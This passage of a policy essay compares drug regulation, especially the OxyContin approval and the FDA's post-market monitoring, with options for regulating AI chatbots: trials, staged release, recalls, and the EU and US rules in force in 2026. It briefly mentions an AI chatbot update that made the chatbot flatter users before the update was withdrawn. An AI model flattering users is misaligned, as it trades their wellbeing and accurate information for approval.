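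Regulators also need to know how much good a product does before they can decide how much risk to accept. AI Now complains that AI policy has concentrated on harm and seldom required proof of benefit. The FDA did require such proof from Purdue, but it accepted evidence that patients had less pain on OxyContin than on placebo after two weeks. The SPACE trial suggests that OxyContin could well have failed if the FDA had required evidence that it improved daily functioning more than other painkillers did after a year.

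For an AI tutor, the equivalent would be an exam that pupils take without the AI. The Turkish school experiment shows that this is practical, and such an exam would have kept the ordinary chatbot from being approved as a tutor. A general chatbot is harder to judge because people use it for many things. Its maker would probably offer user ratings as evidence, but those overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. A regulator modelled on the FDA might accept them anyway. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine, most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogate measures.

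### Stated uses and marketing claims

In 2012 the group Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing asked the FDA to limit opioid labels for non-cancer pain to 90 days. A similar limit in 1995 would have barred Purdue from promoting OxyContin for years of use. Doctors could still have prescribed it off-label for longer, so the limit's effect would have depended largely on whether insurers and hospitals objected. AI Now calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence when the regulator hasn't been rigorous enough.

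A regulator could approve a chatbot separately for tutoring teenagers and for giving medical advice. But anyone can type a medical question into a tutoring app without going through a doctor or pharmacist. The company can train the chatbot to recognise and decline uses the regulator hasn't approved, which isn't possible with a pill. The chatbot would make mistakes, though, and some people it turned away would get no advice at all.

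Controlling marketing might have helped even more with opioids. Purdue's sales staff relied on an untested claim about abuse in the drug's label. A label that only described the evidence would have been much less useful to them, and reviewing marketing material before use could have stopped Purdue's misleading 1998 video. Such a review wouldn't have helped in Canada, where the regulator had approved the misleading claim.

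Marketing control is probably the easiest part of drug approval to apply to AI. A company that wanted to advertise its chatbot as safe for teenagers would first need a study to support the claim. US consumer law already expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, so regulators could start without first defining a frontier model. The main obstacle in the United States is the constitutional protection of speech. AI Now suggests that rules triggered by selling a product may survive a legal challenge better than rules triggered by marketing it. Marketing rules would also do little about products that spread by word of mouth.

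### Staged release and outside advisers

Drug trials increase the number of patients step by step, but approval removes the limit on that number all at once. OxyContin went from a small two-week study to hundreds of thousands of prescriptions in its first year on sale.

If the FDA had started by allowing OxyContin in only ten states, overdose deaths would have been a poor early signal, because the drug added so few at first. Interviewing patients would have worked better. The study that the FDA later ordered found new cases of addiction within a year this way, so a similar study of the first patients might have produced a warning by 1998.

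AI companies could stage a release more easily than drug companies can. Before giving a chatbot a more affectionate voice, a company could offer it to a random tenth of users, then compare their wellbeing with everyone else's after three months. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group first, but it seems to have looked mainly at whether people liked the chatbot and came back. The main obstacle is competition, because a company that waits three months may lose users to one that doesn't. A company also can't stage a release once it has published the model for anyone to download.

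The FDA often consults panels of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. In December 2012 a panel voted 11 to 2 against Zohydro, an extended-release hydrocodone capsule, and the agency approved it the next year. A panel of pain specialists might not have stopped OxyContin in 1995, since many favoured wider use of opioids. Addiction doctors and statisticians would have been more likely to ask for evidence that slow absorption reduced abuse.

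Independent advisers on AI would be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory industry fees to pay for regulators and outside evaluators. AI Now warns that fees have made the FDA answerable to drug companies for its budget. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting a fixed levy that the companies cannot negotiate.

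### Why not a multi-year trial for every release

According to Amodei in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through testing and review. ChatGPT has existed for four years. A company that finished a three-year trial of a frontier model would be seeking approval for a model that its rivals had overtaken long before.

Rare harms also need very large trials. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a first severe mental-health crisis in a year without a chatbot, and two in 1,000 do with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

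(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. This comes to about 23,500, or 47,000 people in all. A large AI company could recruit that many quickly, but half of them would have to avoid chatbots for a year while their friends, schools and employers went on using them.

A more realistic rule would require tests lasting weeks or months before a major release. Longer studies could follow types of use, such as AI companionship, across several versions of a product.

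### Learning by releasing

OpenAI has argued that releasing models is a way to learn about safety. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes progress as a series of gradually improving systems, each of which helps the company make the next one safe. In 2019, the company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. It now prefers to release models as they improve, so that society has time to adapt and the company can see risks it would miss if it relied on theory.

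Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI has reported that people often misused its early models in ways other than those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use exposed failures that its tests had missed.

But limited internal use is very different from release to hundreds of millions of people, so the second example mostly supports releasing in stages. A company also learns from a release only what it measures, as OxyContin's first years on sale showed. An AI company will hear about a bizarre answer within hours, but it may never find out that a user has slowly stopped seeing friends.

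Lessons from one model may not carry over to the next, and OpenAI itself calls them "useful but not definitive". It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release and might be limited to trusted users or controlled settings. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that general release of some models should wait, but they disagree about how often, and about whether a company should make that decision alone.

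### What a delay costs

A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Count the benefit from one month of general use of a sound product as one unit. Let *p* be the chance that the product has a serious hidden fault, *H* the total net harm if the company releases it with the fault, *W* the months of waiting, and *d* the chance that the study finds a fault that is there (its power). Waiting is then worthwhile if

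*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the expected benefit lost. In the table, where all the figures are invented, a faulty product does one unit of net harm a month. Reversible harm ends when the company fixes the fault after a year, so *H* is 12. Lasting harm continues for ten years, so *H* is 120.

| Case | Chance of fault | Wait | Study's power | Benefit lost | Harm avoided | Worth waiting? |
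|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible harm | 10% | 6 months | 80% | 5.4 | 1.0 | No |
| Reversible harm, fault likely | 50% | 6 months | 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Lasting harm | 10% | 6 months | 80% | 5.4 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Lasting harm, fault unlikely | 1% | 6 months | 80% | 5.9 | 1.0 | No |
| Lasting harm, weak study | 10% | 6 months | 20% | 5.4 | 2.4 | No |
| Lasting harm, weak but quick study | 10% | 2 months | 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 | Yes, just |

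With a six-month study of 80% power, waiting for the results makes sense if the chance of a fault is above about 6% for lasting harm, or about 38% for reversible harm. A study can also wrongly reject sound products. If 5% of them were rejected, and each would have been useful for two years, the benefit lost in the third row would rise from 5.4 to about 6.5, and waiting would still be the better choice.

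OxyContin looks like a case of lasting harm with a very weak study, since a two-week trial can hardly detect addiction. Patients would have lost little by waiting for a better trial, because they could already get ordinary oxycodone and slow-release morphine. Users waiting for a new AI model can also keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement. That loss may be small for a more charming companion and large for a model that speeds up medical research. This is hard to judge for AI because nobody has good estimates of *p* or *H*.

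### Deaths from slow approval

Complaints that slow drug approval leads to deaths go back at least to the early 1970s, when the pharmacologist William Wardell pointed out that many medicines reached Britain years before the United States, a delay known as the "drug lag". Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But doctors soon linked practolol to eye damage and dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs did turn out to save lives after heart attacks, so the evidence partly supported both Wardell and the cautious regulators.

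Political pressure usually favours caution, because reporters can find the victims of a bad drug more easily than people who died waiting for a good one. AIDS activists changed this for a while when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. The agency sped up approvals of drugs for deadly diseases, and a 1992 law let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers.

In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This is good evidence that delay can do great harm. But the estimate leaves out deaths from OxyContin, which the FDA approved under the faster system, because the drug was still on sale in 2008.

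### The Amodei plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants governments to approve drugs faster and check AI more strictly. In June 2026 he proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a certain amount of computing power and said the government should be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can with new aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. They wouldn't cover effects on loneliness, learning or mental health, where the comparison with opioids is closest. Anthropic's summary of its proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states.

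In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Unlike a drug trial, the waiting period would let a company sell a much stronger model to the public, but the company couldn't use that model to improve later ones until the period ended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

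Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these steps would gain. In a forecasting model, the 60-to-90-day wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Delaying one training run by six weeks gained only two or three days. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule applying to every new model delays automation far more than a single pause does. Lifland supports the waiting period and would make it longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers Anthropic's idea of good practice badly inadequate.

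Other critics suspect that the plan would mainly help Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the rules itself. The journalist Timothy Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*).

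The cost argument has merit, and the Ada Lovelace Institute raises it too. It is weaker against a proposal that exempts models below a computing threshold, though some smaller models could also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, so driving out small developers might make the rules easier to enforce.

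A company's self-interest doesn't show that a rule is bad, but it is a good reason to let someone else write the tests.

### Duties already in force

Companies already have some duties before release. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company if it refuses, but companies don't need its approval to release a model. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, which is closer to the dangers of a flattering chatbot than anything in Amodei's four categories.

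Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too. Amodei, who supported all three, describes them as transparency laws and says that stronger rules are now necessary.

Another California law, also in force since January 2026, deals more directly with harm to users. It bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Companies must publish the procedure, but they don't have to show before release that it works.

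## Which parts of drug safety monitoring could apply to AI after release

California doesn't require companies to check after release whether their chatbots' procedures for suicidal users work. Drug regulators, by contrast, keep looking for harms after approval, because trials before sale are too small and too short to find all of them. This monitoring, called pharmacovigilance, relies mainly on reports that people send in and health records that regulators search themselves.

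### What reports can show

A US drug company must tell the FDA about harmful events it hears of in people taking its product, even if it doesn't think the drug caused them. It has 15 days to report an event that is serious and not on the label. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, although Canadian hospitals have had to report serious reactions since 2019, under Vanessa's Law.

Regulators then look for patterns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a database holds these reports:

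| | Liver injury | Any other event | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of reports that mention liver injury:

(40 / 500) ÷ (2,000 / 100,000) = 0.08 ÷ 0.02 = 4

Liver injury is four times as common in reports on the new drug as in reports on other drugs. That ratio would easily meet the criteria of Stephen Evans and colleagues, who tried the method on British reports in 2001. They thought a ratio worth investigating if it was at least 2, came from at least three cases and was unlikely to be due to chance.

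The ratio doesn't show how dangerous the drug is. Forty reports could come from 4,000 patients or four million. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported. The ratio can also change while the drug's risk stays the same. If a news story prompts another 500 patients to report headaches, liver injury drops from 8% of the new drug's reports to 4%, and the ratio halves.

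The same calculation could identify a companion app with unusually many reports of delusions. It would miss a harm that all chatbots caused equally, because the ratio only compares products with one another. It would also miss effects too gradual for anyone to report.

AI companies can often calculate rates, which are better than ratios, because they know how many people used each version and for how long. For example, a search of the logs might find signs of delusion in 300 of every million users of one model and 100 of every million users of the next. But these rates only measure worrying conversations. What happens to users afterwards usually takes place outside the chat, and a company can't tell from its logs whether someone who stopped using the model died or lost interest.

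### Searching health records

The 2007 law that let the FDA order safety studies also required it to build a system for searching health records. The agency fully launched this system, called Sentinel, in 2016 after a pilot. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program, which might count the patients who started a certain drug and were later hospitalized with bleeding. They run it and send back totals. Because the records also include patients who took the drug and were fine, the FDA can calculate how often the problem occurs among people taking it.

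After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older drug it was replacing. But in the pilot's records, new dabigatran users were hospitalized with bleeding in the gut 1.6 times per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for new warfarin users. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily for the new drug than for warfarin, whose risks were already well known.

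But that comparison didn't adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of older people on Medicare did, and found about 28% more major gut bleeding with dabigatran, along with fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain. The reports, the quick search and the careful study had each produced different results for gut bleeding.

A regulator could similarly send one query to several AI companies. Their logs are more detailed than a prescription record, which shows that a patient collected the pills but not whether they took them. A log records the time and length of every session and the exact version of the model.

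An insurer can connect a prescription to a later hospital bill because it has both records, while an AI company has only the chat logs, which are the equivalent of the prescription. Tracking harm would mean matching each person's logs to their health records, even though people tell chatbots things they haven't told their doctors. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list privacy and scattered data among the obstacles to following users' health, and think that complaints and reports of severe events are unlikely to be enough on their own.

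The most practical answer might be a panel of perhaps 50,000 volunteers who let independent researchers link their chat histories to their medical records and survey them a few times a year. They could also list the other chatbots they use, because someone who moved to a rival's companion app would otherwise look, in the first company's logs, like someone who had given up companions. Volunteers may be less troubled, or less concerned about privacy, than other users, so the panel would be better for comparing light and heavy use than for estimating how common a harm is in the whole population.

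### The AI that the FDA already monitors

A regulator with real powers already applies these monitoring tools to AI medical devices, such as software that marks possible tumours on scans, but the results so far are poor. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Trials are even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* counts 34 devices with a registered trial.

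The FDA's database of device incidents is not adequate for monitoring AI devices after release. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found many entries missing, vague or misleading. The reports also left out the data used to train the model, which is often the source of the problem.

According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. For example, a radiologist who misses a tumour because the software didn't mark it may never find out, and so can't report it.

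Dolin and colleagues want companies to test formally whether a model has got worse. The company would measure performance at launch (*M*₀) and again later (*M*₁), and raise an alarm if the drop, *M*₀ − *M*₁, exceeded an agreed tolerance by more than chance could explain. The test requires knowing the right answers, which in medicine often arrive late or never. The proposal excludes chatbots because monitoring is an unsolved problem even for simpler models.

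A chatbot's maker could still do part of this by replaying the same few thousand long conversations through every new version and having people grade the replies for flattery or dangerous advice. No drug company can rerun a patient's last two years on a slightly different pill. But the replay would show only whether the chatbot had become worse. It would miss changes in the chatbot's users, which might happen even if the chatbot hadn't become worse.

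### Many users, little time

Large numbers of users can give false comfort about slow harms. The rule of thumb used earlier for Portenoy and Foley's 38 patients shows why. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of some event, independently of the others, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

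Suppose a company follows 1,000 users for four weeks and sees no severe mental-health crises. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per four weeks. If it stayed at that level, almost 4% of users would have a crisis within a year. If the company followed a million users and saw no cases, the upper limit would be 3 in a million. In practice, some of those million people would have crises unrelated to the chatbot.

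Both the study of 1,000 people and the study of a million would miss a harm that takes two years of use to appear, because neither includes anyone in their third year. For that period *n* is zero, so 3/*n* gives no limit on the risk. If a million people use a chatbot for four weeks, their use adds up to about 77,000 years, but all of it comes from their first month.

Only following the same people for more than two years can reveal such a harm. If 1,000 people started and 600 were still answering in the third year, finding no cases that year would give an upper limit of 0.5% on the rate of harm. Even that limit assumes the 400 who dropped out fared no worse than the rest, which was a doubtful assumption in the opioid studies too.

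### Warnings, limits and recalls

When monitoring finds a harm, the mildest response is usually to change the label. OxyContin's stronger warning of 2001 did little to slow its sales, partly because few people are alarmed by a general warning in a leaflet. An AI company can warn specific users, such as someone who has been talking to an AI companion for three hours in the middle of the night. It can also show the warning to a random half of these users and find out whether they log off, sleep better, or learn to dismiss it. But another company's app built on the same model may not show the warning.

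Limits on use are easier to impose on software too. Doctors could skip the opioid training that the FDA made companies offer, whereas a chatbot can enforce its own limits, such as the cap on conversation length that Microsoft put on Bing within days. Users can still switch to another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. Some people made a far more dangerous switch, to heroin, when OxyContin became harder to crush. A regulator that limits one product should therefore track what that product's users switch to.

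The most drastic step is a recall. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for Brookings, argues that the United States should be able to recall AI companions as it recalls drugs and cars. Most recalls of drugs, devices and cars are voluntary, and Bernstein thinks companies cooperate because they know the government could force them. No agency has that power over AI companions. The power could go to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body. Bernstein would also require companies to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with a bot, and asks whether schools should have to report as well. Bernstein answers the objection that reporting would be a burden by saying that companies already collect the data for advertising and training.

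Software can also be simple to recall. Carmakers now fix some defects by sending an update to the car, while the regulator still checks the work, and Bernstein proposes the same for chatbots. OpenAI similarly withdrew an update that had made its chatbot flatter users.

Bernstein is less convincing on what should trigger a recall. The brief describes proposed bans on companions for children as effectively recalls, because a redesigned product could return. But a recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product, while these bans would remove a whole category before anyone had examined each app. There may be good reasons to do that for children, but they are reasons to require approval before sale, which Bernstein also supports. The brief also cites month-long research on ChatGPT as finding that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, which that research couldn't show.

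A sudden recall could hurt the people most attached to the product. Bernstein mentions that people in relationships with AI companions were distressed when companies changed the bots' personalities, and sees this as a reason to act before more people become attached. For people who are already attached, the opioid record suggests giving notice, withdrawing the product gradually where the danger allows, and checking on the heaviest users afterwards.

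Once a developer publishes a model for download, nobody can recall it. Bernstein suggests making Apple and Google remove unsafe AI companions from their app stores, which would stop many casual users. It would not affect copies already running on people's own computers, which send no logs to anyone and show no new warnings. For these open-weight models, monitoring after release can at best inform the decision whether to publish the next one.

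### Studies that recruit in time

The trial the FDA ordered in 2013 failed partly because, by the time it began, the patients it needed had too much to lose by joining. Even successful studies of products already on sale are slow. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* looked at devices approved in 2010 and 2011. By January 2020, companies had completed 25 of the 33 studies the FDA required. Across all the studies with published results, required or not, the median time from start to final results was 5.1 years. At that pace, a study of ChatGPT that began on its launch day would report around the start of 2028.

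Researchers can no longer recruit large numbers of people who have never used a chatbot, but they can still study new products and features, such as an AI tutor that a school system is about to buy or a companion with a new kind of memory. The comparison group should be in place before release. Researchers would enrol people, measure their loneliness or maths skills, publish their analysis plan, and only then randomly choose who gets access first.

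Some of the comparison group will use a rival product, so the study has to be big enough to cope. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a difference of 0.1, about the size of the loneliness effect in the trial that blocked ChatGPT for two weeks, that is about 1,600. Now suppose that 70% of the people offered the product use it, while 40% of the others use something similar. The groups then differ in exposure by only 30 percentage points, and the expected difference between them shrinks to 0.03. Each group now needs about 17,400 people, which is still feasible for a large AI company.

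Staggering access is another way to create a comparison group. If 40 school districts receive an AI tutor in random order, ten each term, researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting. They can also measure effects on whole classrooms, including pupils who don't use the tutor. But the comparison ends after three terms, when the last ten districts get the tutor, so researchers would again miss a harm that takes two years to appear.

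The company could instead hold back a new chatbot feature from a random 2% of users for two or three years. Software companies already run long holdbacks like this to measure effects on revenue. Society would lose very little from the delay, because 98% of users wouldn't wait. Withholding a valuable feature from people who never agreed to take part is harder to justify, so the company should ask for volunteers and randomly choose which of them go without it.

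Model changes complicate any study that long, but researchers can plan for them. Each participant's record should show which version they used each month, and a new group should join with every major release. Researchers could then compare each group's first year with the next group's. If both groups lost friends at the same rate, and the comparison groups didn't, the cause would probably be something the versions had in common. Companies should also keep their retired models so that outsiders can test them if a harm appears late.

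The FDA's predetermined change control plans would help here. In such a plan, a company sets out how it expects to change an AI device and how it will test each change, so that the agency can agree in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported having one. A chatbot's maker could use a similar plan to specify which updates would leave a study's results valid and which would require new participants.

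People outside the company should also be able to see the results. Independent researchers could run their analyses on the company's computers, just as Sentinel analyses run on its partners' computers, so private conversations would not have to leave the company. The researchers would need the right to publish whatever they found, and funding from a levy rather than a grant the company could cancel. They should also keep surveying people who stop using the product, because losing the unhappiest users from a study would make its results look too favorable.

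Finally, a company that misses a deadline has to face a penalty. The opioid makers kept selling their drugs while their trial failed, and withdrawing the drugs would have harmed patients who depended on them. A penalty smaller than withdrawal would be more credible. For example, if a study hadn't enrolled enough people within six months, the company could keep offering the feature to existing users but couldn't advertise it or offer it to new ones. This restriction would apply automatically, so a regulator wouldn't first have to prove the harm that the study was meant to look for.

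### The rules in December 2026

None of the main AI rules in Europe or the United States requires a company to study its product's long-term effects on users. Most call for reports of sudden, serious events.

| Rule | Dates | Main duties after release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
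| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as exam scoring | Main rules start on 2 December 2027 | Monitor performance, report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Main rules start on 2 August 2028 | The same |
| California's frontier law | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's frontier law | Starts in January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
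| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Hire an outside auditor, set internal standards |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready (dates from European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). The monitoring and incident-reporting duties are in a separate chapter of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reports that they have applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. If so, makers of those products must report serious incidents two years before they have to meet the main safety rules.

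The EU AI Act requires companies with high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and keep collecting information on how the systems perform, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. This is the Act's closest equivalent to long-term follow-up. But the high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* are mostly decisions about people, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. Ordinary companion chatbots aren't on the list, no matter how many hours people spend with them.

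The incident rule also has a narrower trigger than the one for drugs. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a company must report once it establishes that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a serious incident. The report is due within 15 days of the company learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two for the most widespread cases. A US drug company must report without first deciding whether its product was responsible. The difference matters because it is usually impossible to tell from a single case whether a chatbot made someone psychotic, so a company that looked at each case separately could honestly find no likely link in any of them.

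Under the EU rule, a company must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This requirement suits AI well because a quick fix could otherwise destroy the evidence.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and that the Commission has published a form for doing so. Reporting doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies worried about lawsuits. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in European Commission (2025) draft guidance, covers malfunctions that lead to harm "directly or indirectly". Deaths and serious damage to health qualify, so a suicide could, but a small loss of social contact across millions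 of users probably wouldn't.

The American state laws are narrower. California's frontier law mainly covers catastrophes, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A hundred suicides that followed separate conversations might never meet that definition. The state's law on companion chatbots is more relevant. From July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though the reports won't include what happened to those users afterwards.

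Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord in September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but needs data on users to learn whether those procedures keep people well.

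The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator the means to get such data. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made July's amendments, lets the AI Office order certain companies to explain their systems, give access to them and preserve records. These include companies that build a chatbot on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does. The office can also bring in independent auditors, withdraw or recall a system, and charge a company that defies it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers would be strong tools for enforcing a long-term study of users, but the office can enforce only duties already in the Act, and the Act doesn't require such a study.
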